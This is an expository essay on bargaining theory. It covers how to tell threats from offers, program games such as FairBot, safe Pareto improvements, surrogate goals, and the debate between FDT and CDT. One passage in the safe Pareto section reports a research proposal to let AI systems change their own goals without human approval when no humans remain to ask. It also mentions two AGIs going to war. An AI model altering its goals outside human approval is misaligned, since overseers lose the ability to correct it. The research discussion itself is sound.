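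| A landlord will evict a tenant who doesn't pay | No threat: he can let the flat to someone who pays | No threat: he would also evict a tenant with no money at all | No threat: otherwise he would still be housing someone for free | Threat if the default is living there free, no threat if it is having no flat |
| A country will retaliate against a nuclear attack | Threat: retaliating gains nothing and risks further strikes | Threat: retaliating against an undeterrable enemy would be pointless | Threat: it would rather have suffered only the attack | No threat if the default is peace, threat if it is an unpunished attack |
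| A bystander will save a drowning child only for $1,000 | Threat if he wants the child to live | Threat if he would otherwise have saved the child for nothing | Threat if he would regret letting the child drown | No threat if the default is that he walks past, threat if it is a free rescue |
| A Responder will refuse $1 out of $10 | Threat: refusing costs her $1 and the Proposer $9 | Threat: she would take $1 from a machine that always offers $1 | Threat: she could have had the $1 | No threat if the default is no deal, threat if it is the Proposer keeping $9 |

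The harm, incentives and cost tests agree in all five cases, but their results depend on what the speaker wants. Suppose the robber would be safer if he killed a victim who resisted, and could then take the wallet anyway. By these three tests he is no longer making a threat, although most people would still call it one. The tests' classification is still useful to the victim. This robber would shoot her if she resisted, whether or not he had expected her to pay, so a reputation for refusing wouldn't protect her, and she is better off knowing his plans and handing over the money.

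Conversely, the landlord's eviction notice would be a threat by the same three tests if the flat would stand empty and evicting the tenant would cost the landlord more than it saved. A reputation for calling such bluffs might then let the tenant keep his home, but he will soon lose it if he treats every eviction notice as blackmail.

The result is strangest in the drowning child case, where a bystander who demands $1,000 to save the child is making a threat if he cares about the child and selling a service if he doesn't. Again, this is sound advice for a parent who can read the bystander's mind, because only the caring bystander will jump in if the parent refuses. But it reverses the usual moral judgement, since the callous bystander seems at least as bad.

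None of the three tests separates deterrence from blackmail. Ellsberg treats both as coercion, the art of influencing someone's choice by threats. The default test can separate them, because a country that gives in to deterrence stays at peace, whereas a blackmail victim who gives in loses money. This works only if both sides accept the same default. Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* uses the Cuban missile crisis to show how two sides can disagree about it. The Americans assumed there would be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets assumed a country could station missiles on its allies' territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were heading for the American blockade, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and practically nothing could count as extortion compared with that.

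Refusing to give in to threats is itself a threat by the harm test. In Mechanical Blackmail, a target who refuses after the letter arrives harms both herself and the blackmailer, and the prospect of this harm makes the policy work. The incentives test gives the same result because an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who sends the letter regardless of the target's policy. The cost test does too, because a refuser who receives the letter would have lost less by paying. If these tests define a threat, an agent can't follow a rule against both making threats and giving in to them.

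### The unfair split

*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, a LessWrong discussion from July 2026, describes a Proposer who plans to keep $9. He wants more money and has no wish to hurt the Responder. She tells him that if he offers less than $5, she will make sure they both get nothing. She has committed to this only because she thinks he will give in. The post compares her to someone who threatens to break up with a partner over a load of dishes, which people do only when they expect the partner to give in. LessWrong's usual advice is to resist the breakup threat but give the Responder her $5, and the post asks how the two cases differ.

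One commenter recommended refusing low offers only some of the time, as Yudkowsky does, because this destroys less value and shows less spite. The original poster thought this was a good strategy but still a threat. The poster is right by the harm test, because whenever the responder refuses $4 after an unlucky roll, she loses $4 and the proposer loses $6.

Another commenter proposed that a threat is a consequence that the wider culture considers illegitimate. Telling someone you will call the police if he breaks into your house is not a threat, because people normally call the police about burglars. On this view, a Responder may refuse anything below $5, but she makes a threat if she refuses anything below $9, because she is trying to get more than her share. The commenter admitted that it is very hard to say which consequences are legitimate.

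A third participant doubted that the payoffs could ever provide the answer. Suppose Alice wants to split some apples evenly, but Bob objects that each apple is worth two units of utility to him and only one to her. Utilities have no common scale, so any notion of fairness that settles their argument must come from outside the game.

Armstrong thinks fairness doesn't settle whether something is extortion, because you can extort someone into treating you fairly. He says many boycotts during the civil rights movement would count as extortion, depending on what counts as the default. If he is right, the $5 threshold could still be a threat even if it is fair.

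The most direct reply in the discussion was to accept that the Responder is making a threat and to drop the blanket rule against making threats or giving in to them. If a Proposer will give $8 to someone who threatens him and $2 to anyone else, the Responder should threaten him. Once she has committed to refusing less than $8, he does better by giving in occasionally than by always offering $5. The rule would therefore cost each player money in some games. An advantage of this reply is that nobody needs to define fairness to decide what counts as a threat, although the Proposer still needs a standard for how rarely to give in.

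### Who picks the default

Nesov had raised the general problem in 2010. People think of doing nothing as the default, so they call it blackmail when someone leaves them only worse options, and bargaining when they can end up better off. But by the time you receive a demand, the default is no longer possible, and it isn't obvious why an impossible outcome should affect your choice. Without that default, refraining from harm looks the same as doing good, so the blackmailer could describe leaving your car intact as a gift. *Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, since in each case both sides do better by agreeing on a payment than by letting the worst happen.

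Nesov suspected that "blackmail" is what it feels like when your mind recommends not cooperating, for reasons you can't observe. If he is right, "don't respond to blackmail" is not very useful advice, because the hard part is sorting demands into blackmail and trade, and the rule adds only that you should act on the result. An artificial agent or a stranger with different intuitions could accept the same rule and refuse different demands.

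Philosophers studying coercion have met the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that threats and offers have the same logical form, since in both cases someone will bring about a consequence if and only if the other person acts in a certain way. A robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". In an influential 1969 paper, Robert Nozick compared proposals with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". He described a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so he classed the proposal as a threat.

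Michael Gorr went further and let the recipient's preferences decide every case. One objection, given in the encyclopedia, is that on this view an employer who proposed to fire workers for shirking would be coercing them, because they would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. According to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, Harry Frankfurt complained that the normal course of events is an unstable baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is making them a less attractive offer, not threatening them.

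Alan Wertheimer chose a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, usually by violating his rights. This explains the slave's case but does not settle the drowning child's. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion* point out that if the victim has no right to an easy rescue, a passer-by can demand an exorbitant fee for it without making a threat. Kiener reports in *Coercion* that critics of moralized accounts consider them circular. These critics also think a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, even if the coercion is legitimate.

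A moral baseline creates a further problem when bargainers have different moral standards. Each can sincerely classify the other's demand as a threat and refuse it on principle, which is how the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's example ended up at war. Armstrong thinks having a default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to it once they know it. That is plausible within one society, but doesn't help parties who have yet to agree on a default and who each gain by moving it. In one of Armstrong's examples, a negotiator insists that he would love to compromise but can't control his army, so that any restraint will look like a favour. In another, two people with food and water to trade will both die if they don't agree, and it is unclear whether their default can be an outcome that neither would ever allow.

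Some of Nesov's commenters tried to avoid needing a default by looking at what the other side will do in future. Blackmailers who know that you pay will spend more effort digging up dirt on you, while traders who know that you buy will stock more of what you want. You would therefore like blackmailers to choose someone else and traders to choose you. This test separates the robber from the landlord without appealing to morality. It is less helpful to the Proposer, who would rather meet a Responder with a $5 threshold than nobody, but would prefer one who accepts any offer. Whether he should welcome the Responder with the threshold depends on which alternative he compares her with, so he still needs a default.

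### Threats as moves in a game

Schiller's *Is that a threat?* treats threats as speech acts, things that people do by speaking, and models them with game theory. On this account, someone who makes a threat is trying to get the other player to accept that they are now in a different game, where the other player's preferred move is likely to bring retaliation.

Schiller borrows an example from a textbook. Big Monkey chooses whether to wait or climb, and then Little Monkey chooses between the same two options. Big Monkey's payoff is listed first.

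| | Little Monkey waits | Little Monkey climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Big Monkey waits** | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| **Big Monkey climbs** | 4, 4 | 5, 3 |

If Big Monkey waits, Little Monkey does best by climbing, which gives Big Monkey 9 and Little Monkey 1. So Little Monkey announces that he will wait no matter what. If Big Monkey believes him, she climbs and they get 4 each. If Little Monkey carried out the threat, he would lose 1 and Big Monkey would lose 9, the same amounts the Responder and the Proposer lose when the Responder refuses $1.

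Unlike the harm test, Schiller's account doesn't require the retaliation to leave the speaker worse off. In another example, Wedge tells Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza, and this is a threat even if she would enjoy punching him. A robber who would gladly shoot is also making a threat under this account, so it fits ordinary English better than the harm test does.

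Schiller distinguishes threats from warnings by whether the speaker is changing the game or describing it. If Luke tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, Luke is giving a warning, because he has no control over what she does. Wedge herself would be giving a warning if there were a convention that whoever takes the last slice gets punched, and Biggs ought to know about it. Likewise, a landlord who reminds a tenant of the lease terms is giving a warning. A Responder who announces a $5 threshold makes a threat if people expect Responders to accept any offer, but gives a warning if everybody knows that Responders refuse low offers.

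A threat is hardest to tell from a warning when the speaker has already made up her mind. Schiller imagines someone who sees you start across a rope bridge and says "If you cross I'll push you!" The speaker has long believed that she would do this, and is surprised that you didn't know. Schiller doesn't settle whether this is a threat or a warning, because it can be unclear whether people are reporting a firm position or creating one. A logically precommitted Responder is in the same position when she tells a Proposer about her policy. If he can already predict it, she needn't say anything, and if she stays silent there is no speech act to classify. He still has to decide what to offer, and he will lose the same amount if she refuses, whatever her policy is called.

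### Threats that pass as offers

A threatener who knows how others will classify his demands may be able to change himself so that those demands pass as offers. Suppose a vandal asks a shopkeeper for $100 in return for not breaking a window that would cost her $500 to replace. Breaking it would bring him nothing and expose him to a risk he would pay $20 to avoid. His demand is a threat by all four tests.

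Now suppose he first acquires a taste for breaking glass, worth $50 to him each time. Breaking the window would then gain him $30 instead of harming him. He would break it even if the shopkeeper couldn't respond to incentives, and he is no worse off than if he had never asked for money. The default without any bargaining is now that he breaks the window, so paying him $100 saves the shopkeeper $400. By all four tests he is now offering her a bargain.

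A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that this gives people who want to extort you a reason to make themselves sadistic, and suggested assuming that they wouldn't have done so unless they expected you to respond to incentives. The shopkeeper should therefore apply the incentives test to the vandal's choice of preferences instead of his choice of act, by asking why he likes breaking glass. If he acquired the taste because he expected shopkeepers to pay, he made a threat by changing himself, and she should treat it as one. If he always had the taste, her willingness to pay didn't create it, and buying him off may be sensible.

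*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* draws a different lesson from the same trick. Its basic reason for judging proposals by a moral baseline is that a sadist can claim his morbid fantasies are part of his normal baseline. A moral baseline does classify the vandal's proposal as a threat, since he has no right to break the window even if he enjoys it. But it also classifies proposals from vandals who were born enjoying it as threats, and a shopkeeper who refuses to pay them loses her window without deterring anyone from becoming a vandal.

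The shopkeeper can't use the vandal's history unless he knows it, and the vandal has every reason to hide it. As with rocks and boulders, the target may see only how the other side behaves now. The vandal may not even need to change, because looking sadistic or irrational can be enough. Schiller cites President Nixon's "madman theory", according to which the North Vietnamese would sue for peace if they believed he might do anything to end the war. Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, making the victim unsure of what would be rational, and appearing or actually being irrational.

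Sometimes nobody adopted the preferences on purpose. Armstrong describes a photographer who sells pictures of adulterous couples back to them. If he follows couples around to do this, he is a blackmailer. If he caught them in the background of another picture, he could say he is charging a reasonable fee for suppressing it. But suppose photographers don't deliberately seek out places where such couples meet, and only those who happen to work near these places earn enough to stay in the job. None of them planned to extort anyone, but they are still there because couples pay. A target who asked only the shopkeeper's question about motives would clear all of them, so the target also has to ask whether payments keep such people in business.

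Anger at low offers may have a similar history. A Responder who would rather have revenge than $2 doesn't harm herself by refusing $2, so by the harm test she isn't making a threat. But if anger evolved because it made her ancestors' refusals predictable, she has it because other people gave in to it, and her refusal is a threat after all. Even so, if the Proposer offers $2 to show that he can't be threatened, he will probably just lose the deal, because she was capable of anger long before he chose his offer.

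## Conditional commitments that reduce the harm of threats

In Chicken, two drivers who have both committed to going straight crash because neither made that commitment conditional on the other's. An example of a conditional commitment is "I will cooperate if you have made the same promise." Such commitments let even CDT agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They don't stop bargainers from making incompatible demands, but they can make the resulting conflict much less harmful.

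### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study conditional commitments through program games. Each player submits a computer program, each program receives the other's source code, and the programs then make the players' moves. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of this game. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had already described a simple example for the prisoner's dilemma in the 1980s:

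> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

Suppose again that mutual cooperation pays $2 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other player nothing. If both players submit this program, they get $2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch.

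This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code would make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replace simulation with proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck waiting for each other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

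1. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
2. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof of S, so the system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
3. By the theorem, S is provable. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

This works even if the two FairBots are written in different programming languages. A practical version would search only for proofs up to a certain length, and a bounded form of the theorem shows that this version also works if the limit is high enough. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a similar program that searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too.

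FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the axioms prove only truths. But it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though defecting would earn $3. PrudentBot corrects this by cooperating only if it can also prove, using slightly stronger axioms, that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

| Program submitted | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against an exact copy |
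|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only with identical code | $3 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| FairBot | $2 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| PrudentBot | $3 | $1 | $2 | $2 | $2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other two in every column, but no program does best against every possible opponent. Someone could always write an opponent that defects against PrudentBot and cooperates with every other program.

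### What a CDT agent gains

In a program game, unlike in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player's program reads the one the agent submits, so submitting FairBot causes another FairBot to cooperate. Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to the other player having submitted FairBot, and 1 − *p* to a program that always defects. Submitting FairBot is then worth 1 + *p* dollars on average, while a program that always defects is worth $1. CDT therefore recommends FairBot over always defecting whenever *p* is above zero.

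The agent needs neither updatelessness nor logical dependence for this, because the program is a binding device like Schelling's bet. Once the agent has submitted it, the agent has no later chance to defect. But the submission must be able to affect the other side's response. In Retro Blackmail it can't, because the researcher bases her prediction on older code.

Program games also have many equilibria. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarizes the general result that any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium if each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is $1. One player could therefore submit a program that cooperates two thirds of the time if the other player submits a particular program that always cooperates, and defects against any other program.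 The other player does best to submit that program, because they then get an average of $1.33 instead of $1.

In the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can guarantee anything better than a loss of $100, because the other can always press Nuke. One player can submit the program "defect if the other program always cooperates, and otherwise press Nuke". If the other submits a program that always cooperates, the two programs are in equilibrium, and the cooperating player gets nothing. Conditional commitments can therefore support extortion as well as cooperation. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot don't settle which equilibrium to choose in more complicated games.

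Players may also fail to reach any equilibrium. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), two people use AI assistants to arrange a meeting in one of three slots. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0.

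A player could submit a program that demands their favourite slot but yields to any program that always demands the opponent's favourite. An opponent who expects this does best to submit such a stubborn program. Giving in brings 1 for certain, while a stubborn demand brings 3 if the other program yields, so demanding is better if the chance of yielding is above one third. If both players think it is, both submit stubborn programs and they don't meet.

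### A delay before commitments bind

One proposal for avoiding such clashes is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding. Each side would announce its demand and could withdraw it until the delay ended. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes a case in which two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. With a delay, they would notice that their demands add up to 120% while they could still withdraw them.

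But someone would still have to back down, and DiGiovanni points out that a system known to back down invites higher demands. A delay therefore prevents only clashes caused by ignorance, not stubbornness. It also does little about logical precommitment, which takes effect without being announced.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Bargainers who can't agree on a split may still agree to make their disagreements less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, propose doing this with a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to the players' instructions to their delegates that leaves every player at least as well off however the original conflict would have turned out. For example, two countries about to go to war over territory could hold a lottery for it instead, with each country's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

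In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each government appoints a representative, who decides whether to send an army to demand the desert or use the army only for defence.

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country could also raise no army and send only its leader to make the demand. But a country with an army would invade one without, so a representative who is free to choose will always raise an army. The governments can't predict whether their representatives will demand the desert, so they tell both not to raise armies and to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were as bad as war.

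The representatives now face the same numbers as in the table, so they should choose as before. If both demand the desert, however, there is no war and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The other three outcomes are still worth the same. Each government makes its instructions conditional on the other's, so that neither is left without an army while the other has one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can implement any SPI as a program equilibrium, provided that each would by default get at least what they could guarantee themselves.

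In the symmetric equilibrium of this game, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instructions raise that average to 1. The governments don't need to know these figures to see that the instructions can't make them worse off. They also don't need to agree on what is fair, because a country whose representative would have won the desert still wins it.

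The argument assumes that representatives play games with the same payoff structure in the same way. This may not hold if they care about other features of the situation. For instance, a representative who hates war for its own sake might make bolder demands when there are no armies, regardless of the instructions about payoffs.

The governments also needed a harmless option that nobody would otherwise have used. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments can sometimes replace such an option. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. Instead of driving, the players write down "dare" or "swerve" and arrange payments that give them the same payoffs as the original game. If both write "dare", nobody crashes, but each ends up with −9 because together they pay 24 to an outsider.

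The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance, and the players split the price equally whatever they write. If each writes "dare" one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. If the outsider pays that much, the players' average combined payoff rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest total available in the game. The scheme requires that players can transfer utility like money and that the buyer can't influence how they play.

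### Surrogate goals

The same idea can protect the target of a threat. The target adopts a surrogate goal, which is a new goal that doesn't matter by its original standards, in the hope that blackmailers will threaten the new goal instead. Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants money but cares more about staying alive. Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him, so she makes herself also care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If she refuses to pay and he makes it, she will be horrified but still alive.

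A surrogate goal reduces the harm from threats that are carried out, but not the amount the target pays. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens damage of $1,000,000 and carries out the threat whenever the target refuses. A target that pays 95% of the time loses an average of $950 in payments and $50,000 in damage. If the blackmailer threatens a surrogate goal instead, the target still loses the $950 but, by its original standards, avoids the $50,000. The blackmailer collects as much as before, so he has no reason to punish the target for adopting the surrogate goal.

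The blackmailer also needs a reason to switch to the new, harmless threat. DiGiovanni suggests that the target should give in to it as often as it would to an ordinary threat that was slightly worse for the blackmailer to carry out. The blackmailer then does slightly better by choosing the harmless threat. Giving in more often would attract more blackmail, and giving in less often might lead blackmailers to return to the original threat.

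This balance is hard to get right, because the cost of making a platinum sphere could change or differ between blackmailers. A better surrogate might be the blackmailer burning his own money, since he could burn about as much as the original threat would have cost him. Bob might also threaten Alice's life and the sphere together to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests that she mind larger spheres more, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a bigger one.

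Bob must also believe that Alice's goals have changed. After the change, she has a reason to hide it, because people who know about her new goal can threaten it. She should therefore announce the change before making it. If Bob doesn't believe her, he will threaten her life, as he would have done anyway, and she will still care about staying alive. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the blackmailer.

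Artificial agents may find it easier to make credible commitments, because others could inspect or simulate them, and programmers could include a surrogate goal from the start. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency could also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more tempting.

Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, objected that the change wouldn't be stable. Alice now cares about the sphere, so she has a reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to remove the first one so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that Alice could also commit to making no further changes. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. It will respond to threats about spheres as though it cared about spheres if that is the best policy.

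### Would bargainers accept an SPI?

Making conflict less harmful could encourage people to demand more, just as insurance can encourage carelessness. In the desert example, the representatives have no reason to become bolder, because their instructions are still to act as if a clash were as bad as war. But a government that expects clashes to be harmless might appoint a tougher representative. The other government would then have a reason to reject the SPI.

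DiGiovanni proposes accepting an SPI only with agents who demand no more than they would have if you had refused it. This test may not be strict enough. Suppose an agent demands 60% from everyone because it expects most of them to accept an SPI, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that they wouldn't. It passes the test, but it is more likely to end up in a real conflict with anyone who refuses. A stricter test would require the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known that the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled which test is needed. To pass the stricter one, an agent would probably have to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments, so that it already cares about the surrogate when it decides how much to demand.

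Agents also have to agree on which SPI to use, which could recreate their original dispute. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé offer a partial solution based on programs that can renegotiate. Each program starts with its usual demand. If the demands clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule selects an outcome from the overlap. In the meeting example, the programs could settle on the third slot.

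DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players lose nothing by being willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee each side the lowest payoff it could get from an efficient outcome. That is roughly what each side would have got by giving in completely, so renegotiating this far doesn't reward an opponent for being stubborn.

The value of this guarantee depends on the game. In the version of Chicken where each driver loses 100 in a crash, a driver who gives in loses only 1, so renegotiation cuts the loss from 100 to at most 1. In the Ultimatum Game, a player who gives in completely gets $1, so renegotiation guarantees each player only $1 of the $10. Renegotiation is therefore much better at preventing destruction than at saving the gains from a deal. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that players won't always improve on the guaranteed minimum.

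The proof assumes that nobody bargains harder against a program just because it is willing to renegotiate. The 2026 agenda defends a version of this assumption in which the program withholds its offer from anyone who bargains harder for that reason, so they have nothing to gain. But the published program makes its offer unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni thinks a conditional offer would fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it. The assumption could also fail if some agents, fearing exploitation, avoid studying their opponents closely and respond only to whether an opponent uses SPIs. They might then bargain harder against everyone who does.

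DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that early systems or their developers might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval. If a conflict left no humans to ask, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for such cases and includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would prevent the use of SPIs later.

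## Whether losing to threats counts against a theory of rational choice

Conditional commitments can limit what an agent loses to threats, but they don't settle whether its decision theory is to blame for the losses. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the theory, and argue that FDT is better because its followers attract less blackmail and end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that a predictor can reward a disposition without making the resulting acts rational. Each side counts gains in a way that assumes its own answer, so the blackmail cases alone don't decide the matter. CDT is harder to defend when a CDT agent buys boxes from a seller at a loss, because the agent was free to walk away.

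### The argument from results

Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by the average utility its followers would get if they faced the same problem many times. In Mechanical Blackmail with a perfect predictor, CDT and EDT agents lose $1,000 each time, while FDT agents lose nothing.

No theory can win everywhere, though. An agent that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet will usually do badly, but it will beat everyone else if a mind reader gives a million dollars to followers of that rule. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore compare theories only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. According to Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017), a problem is fair if it pays $10 to anyone who chooses X and nothing to anyone who chooses Y, but unfair if it pays the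 $10 only to agents who chose X because of its place in the alphabet. In the unfair problem, the payment depends on the agents' reasoning as well as their choice.

By this standard Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor's behavior doesn't depend on why an agent would take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the problem "doesn't punish rational agents; it punishes two-boxers". The mechanical blackmailer's behavior doesn't depend on why a target would refuse, either. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem and better in some, and they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which it loses to a rival.

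Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might escape. The punishment depends only on what the agent does, so the game seems to meet their definition of fairness, yet it is intuitively unfair to FDT. They would prefer to compare the FDT agent's score in this game with a CDT agent's score in the matching game, where anyone who acts as a copy of a CDT agent does is punished. But they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether there always is one.

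### What a predictor rewards

Causal decision theorists answered this kind of argument long before anyone proposed FDT. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce all held that Newcomb's problem penalises rational agents. A one-boxer gets rich because the predictor rewarded its disposition, and it would have been $1,000 richer if it had taken both boxes. Similarly, an FDT agent that never gets a blackmail letter has a better set of options than a CDT agent that does. If both get the letter, the CDT agent does better because it pays. Parfit's view fits this reply, since he thought it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

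Yudkowsky and Soares accept that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain why a bad theory sometimes wins. But that explanation requires already knowing that the theory is bad, as we do with the alphabetical rule, which fails almost everywhere else. Whether FDT is bad is the point in dispute. They add that an agent may be unable to choose its decision procedure but can still choose its actions, and predictably taking one box is all it needs to do to get the million.

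Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness hides the same dispute. He asks what it means for an outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is evidence of the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that the outcome would have been different had the agent acted differently, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz allows that on another reading FDT agents do better in many fair problems, though not all, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

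Schwarz also proposes measuring success differently, by giving agents a wide range of decision problems, ignoring how they got into them, and seeing who does best. A purely selfish CDT agent then generally beats a purely selfish FDT agent, because the CDT agent pays the blackmailer and takes both transparent boxes. Schwarz concedes that he can't prove this is the better test. It leaves out the effect FDT's defenders want to count: an agent's policy influences which problems it faces.

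### A one-dollar blackmailer and a reluctant father

Schwarz uses a small demand to make FDT's advice to refuse blackmail look worse. Suppose a blackmailer who is an extremely reliable predictor will keep a secret that would ruin you for a single payment of $1, and you are certain nothing like this will ever happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane to refuse. He argues that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", because you are already being blackmailed, even if you are the kind of person who rarely is.

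A commenter on the review objected that an FDT agent would pay if the blackmailer made mistakes and the demand was small enough. Schwarz agreed, but replied that some blackmailers are reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing to pay even $1. By the earlier condition for refusing, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if refusing makes blackmail less than a millionth as likely as it would be if the agent paid. The agent therefore pays any blackmailer who picks at least one target in a hundred thousand blindly. Schwarz's example is possible, but it requires a predictor far better than any human.

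In a second example, Procreation, FDT agents seem to do worse over their whole lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and is happy.

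Some readers replied that the two sons don't face the same problem, since only the FDT agent's existence depends on the answer. Others pointed out that the father can have faced the same choice only if he had the same belief about his own father, and so on back through an endless line of ancestors. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. The line needn't be endless either, because an ancestor who was wrong about his father could have started it. The objection that the sons face different problems is stronger. The CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT, much as a dove benefits when other Responders reject low offers.

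Another commenter's example, which Schwarz tidied up, has much lower stakes. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back and convinces him that on Monday she had worked out what FDT would recommend in this situation. She says she was so amused that it recommends returning the $9 that she paid him $20 instead of $10. An FDT agent in Fred's place returns the $9 and keeps $11. This looks foolish when he has $20 in his wallet, but if Alice is telling the truth, people who would have kept the $9 got only $10. Fred's choice has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, but without the gratitude for a rescue that makes paying feel right.

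Schwarz accepts that blackmail resistance is useful and thinks evolution may have favoured it, but he would produce it by giving a CDT agent pride. An agent with enough pride would rather ruin the blackmailer along with itself than submit, so it refuses and rarely gets blackmailed. Likewise, a prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own will cooperate. A defender of FDT objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them.

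Pride is also less precise than FDT. If a blackmailer would make the threat regardless of the target's policy, an FDT agent pays the $1,000, while a proud agent refuses and loses $1,000,000. But pride can protect a CDT agent in Retro Blackmail if its programmers include it from the start, because the researcher will find it in the original code.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a harsher example, called Bomb, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb there because she predicted you would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted you would take the left-hand box, she would have put no bomb in it. She makes one mistake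 in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

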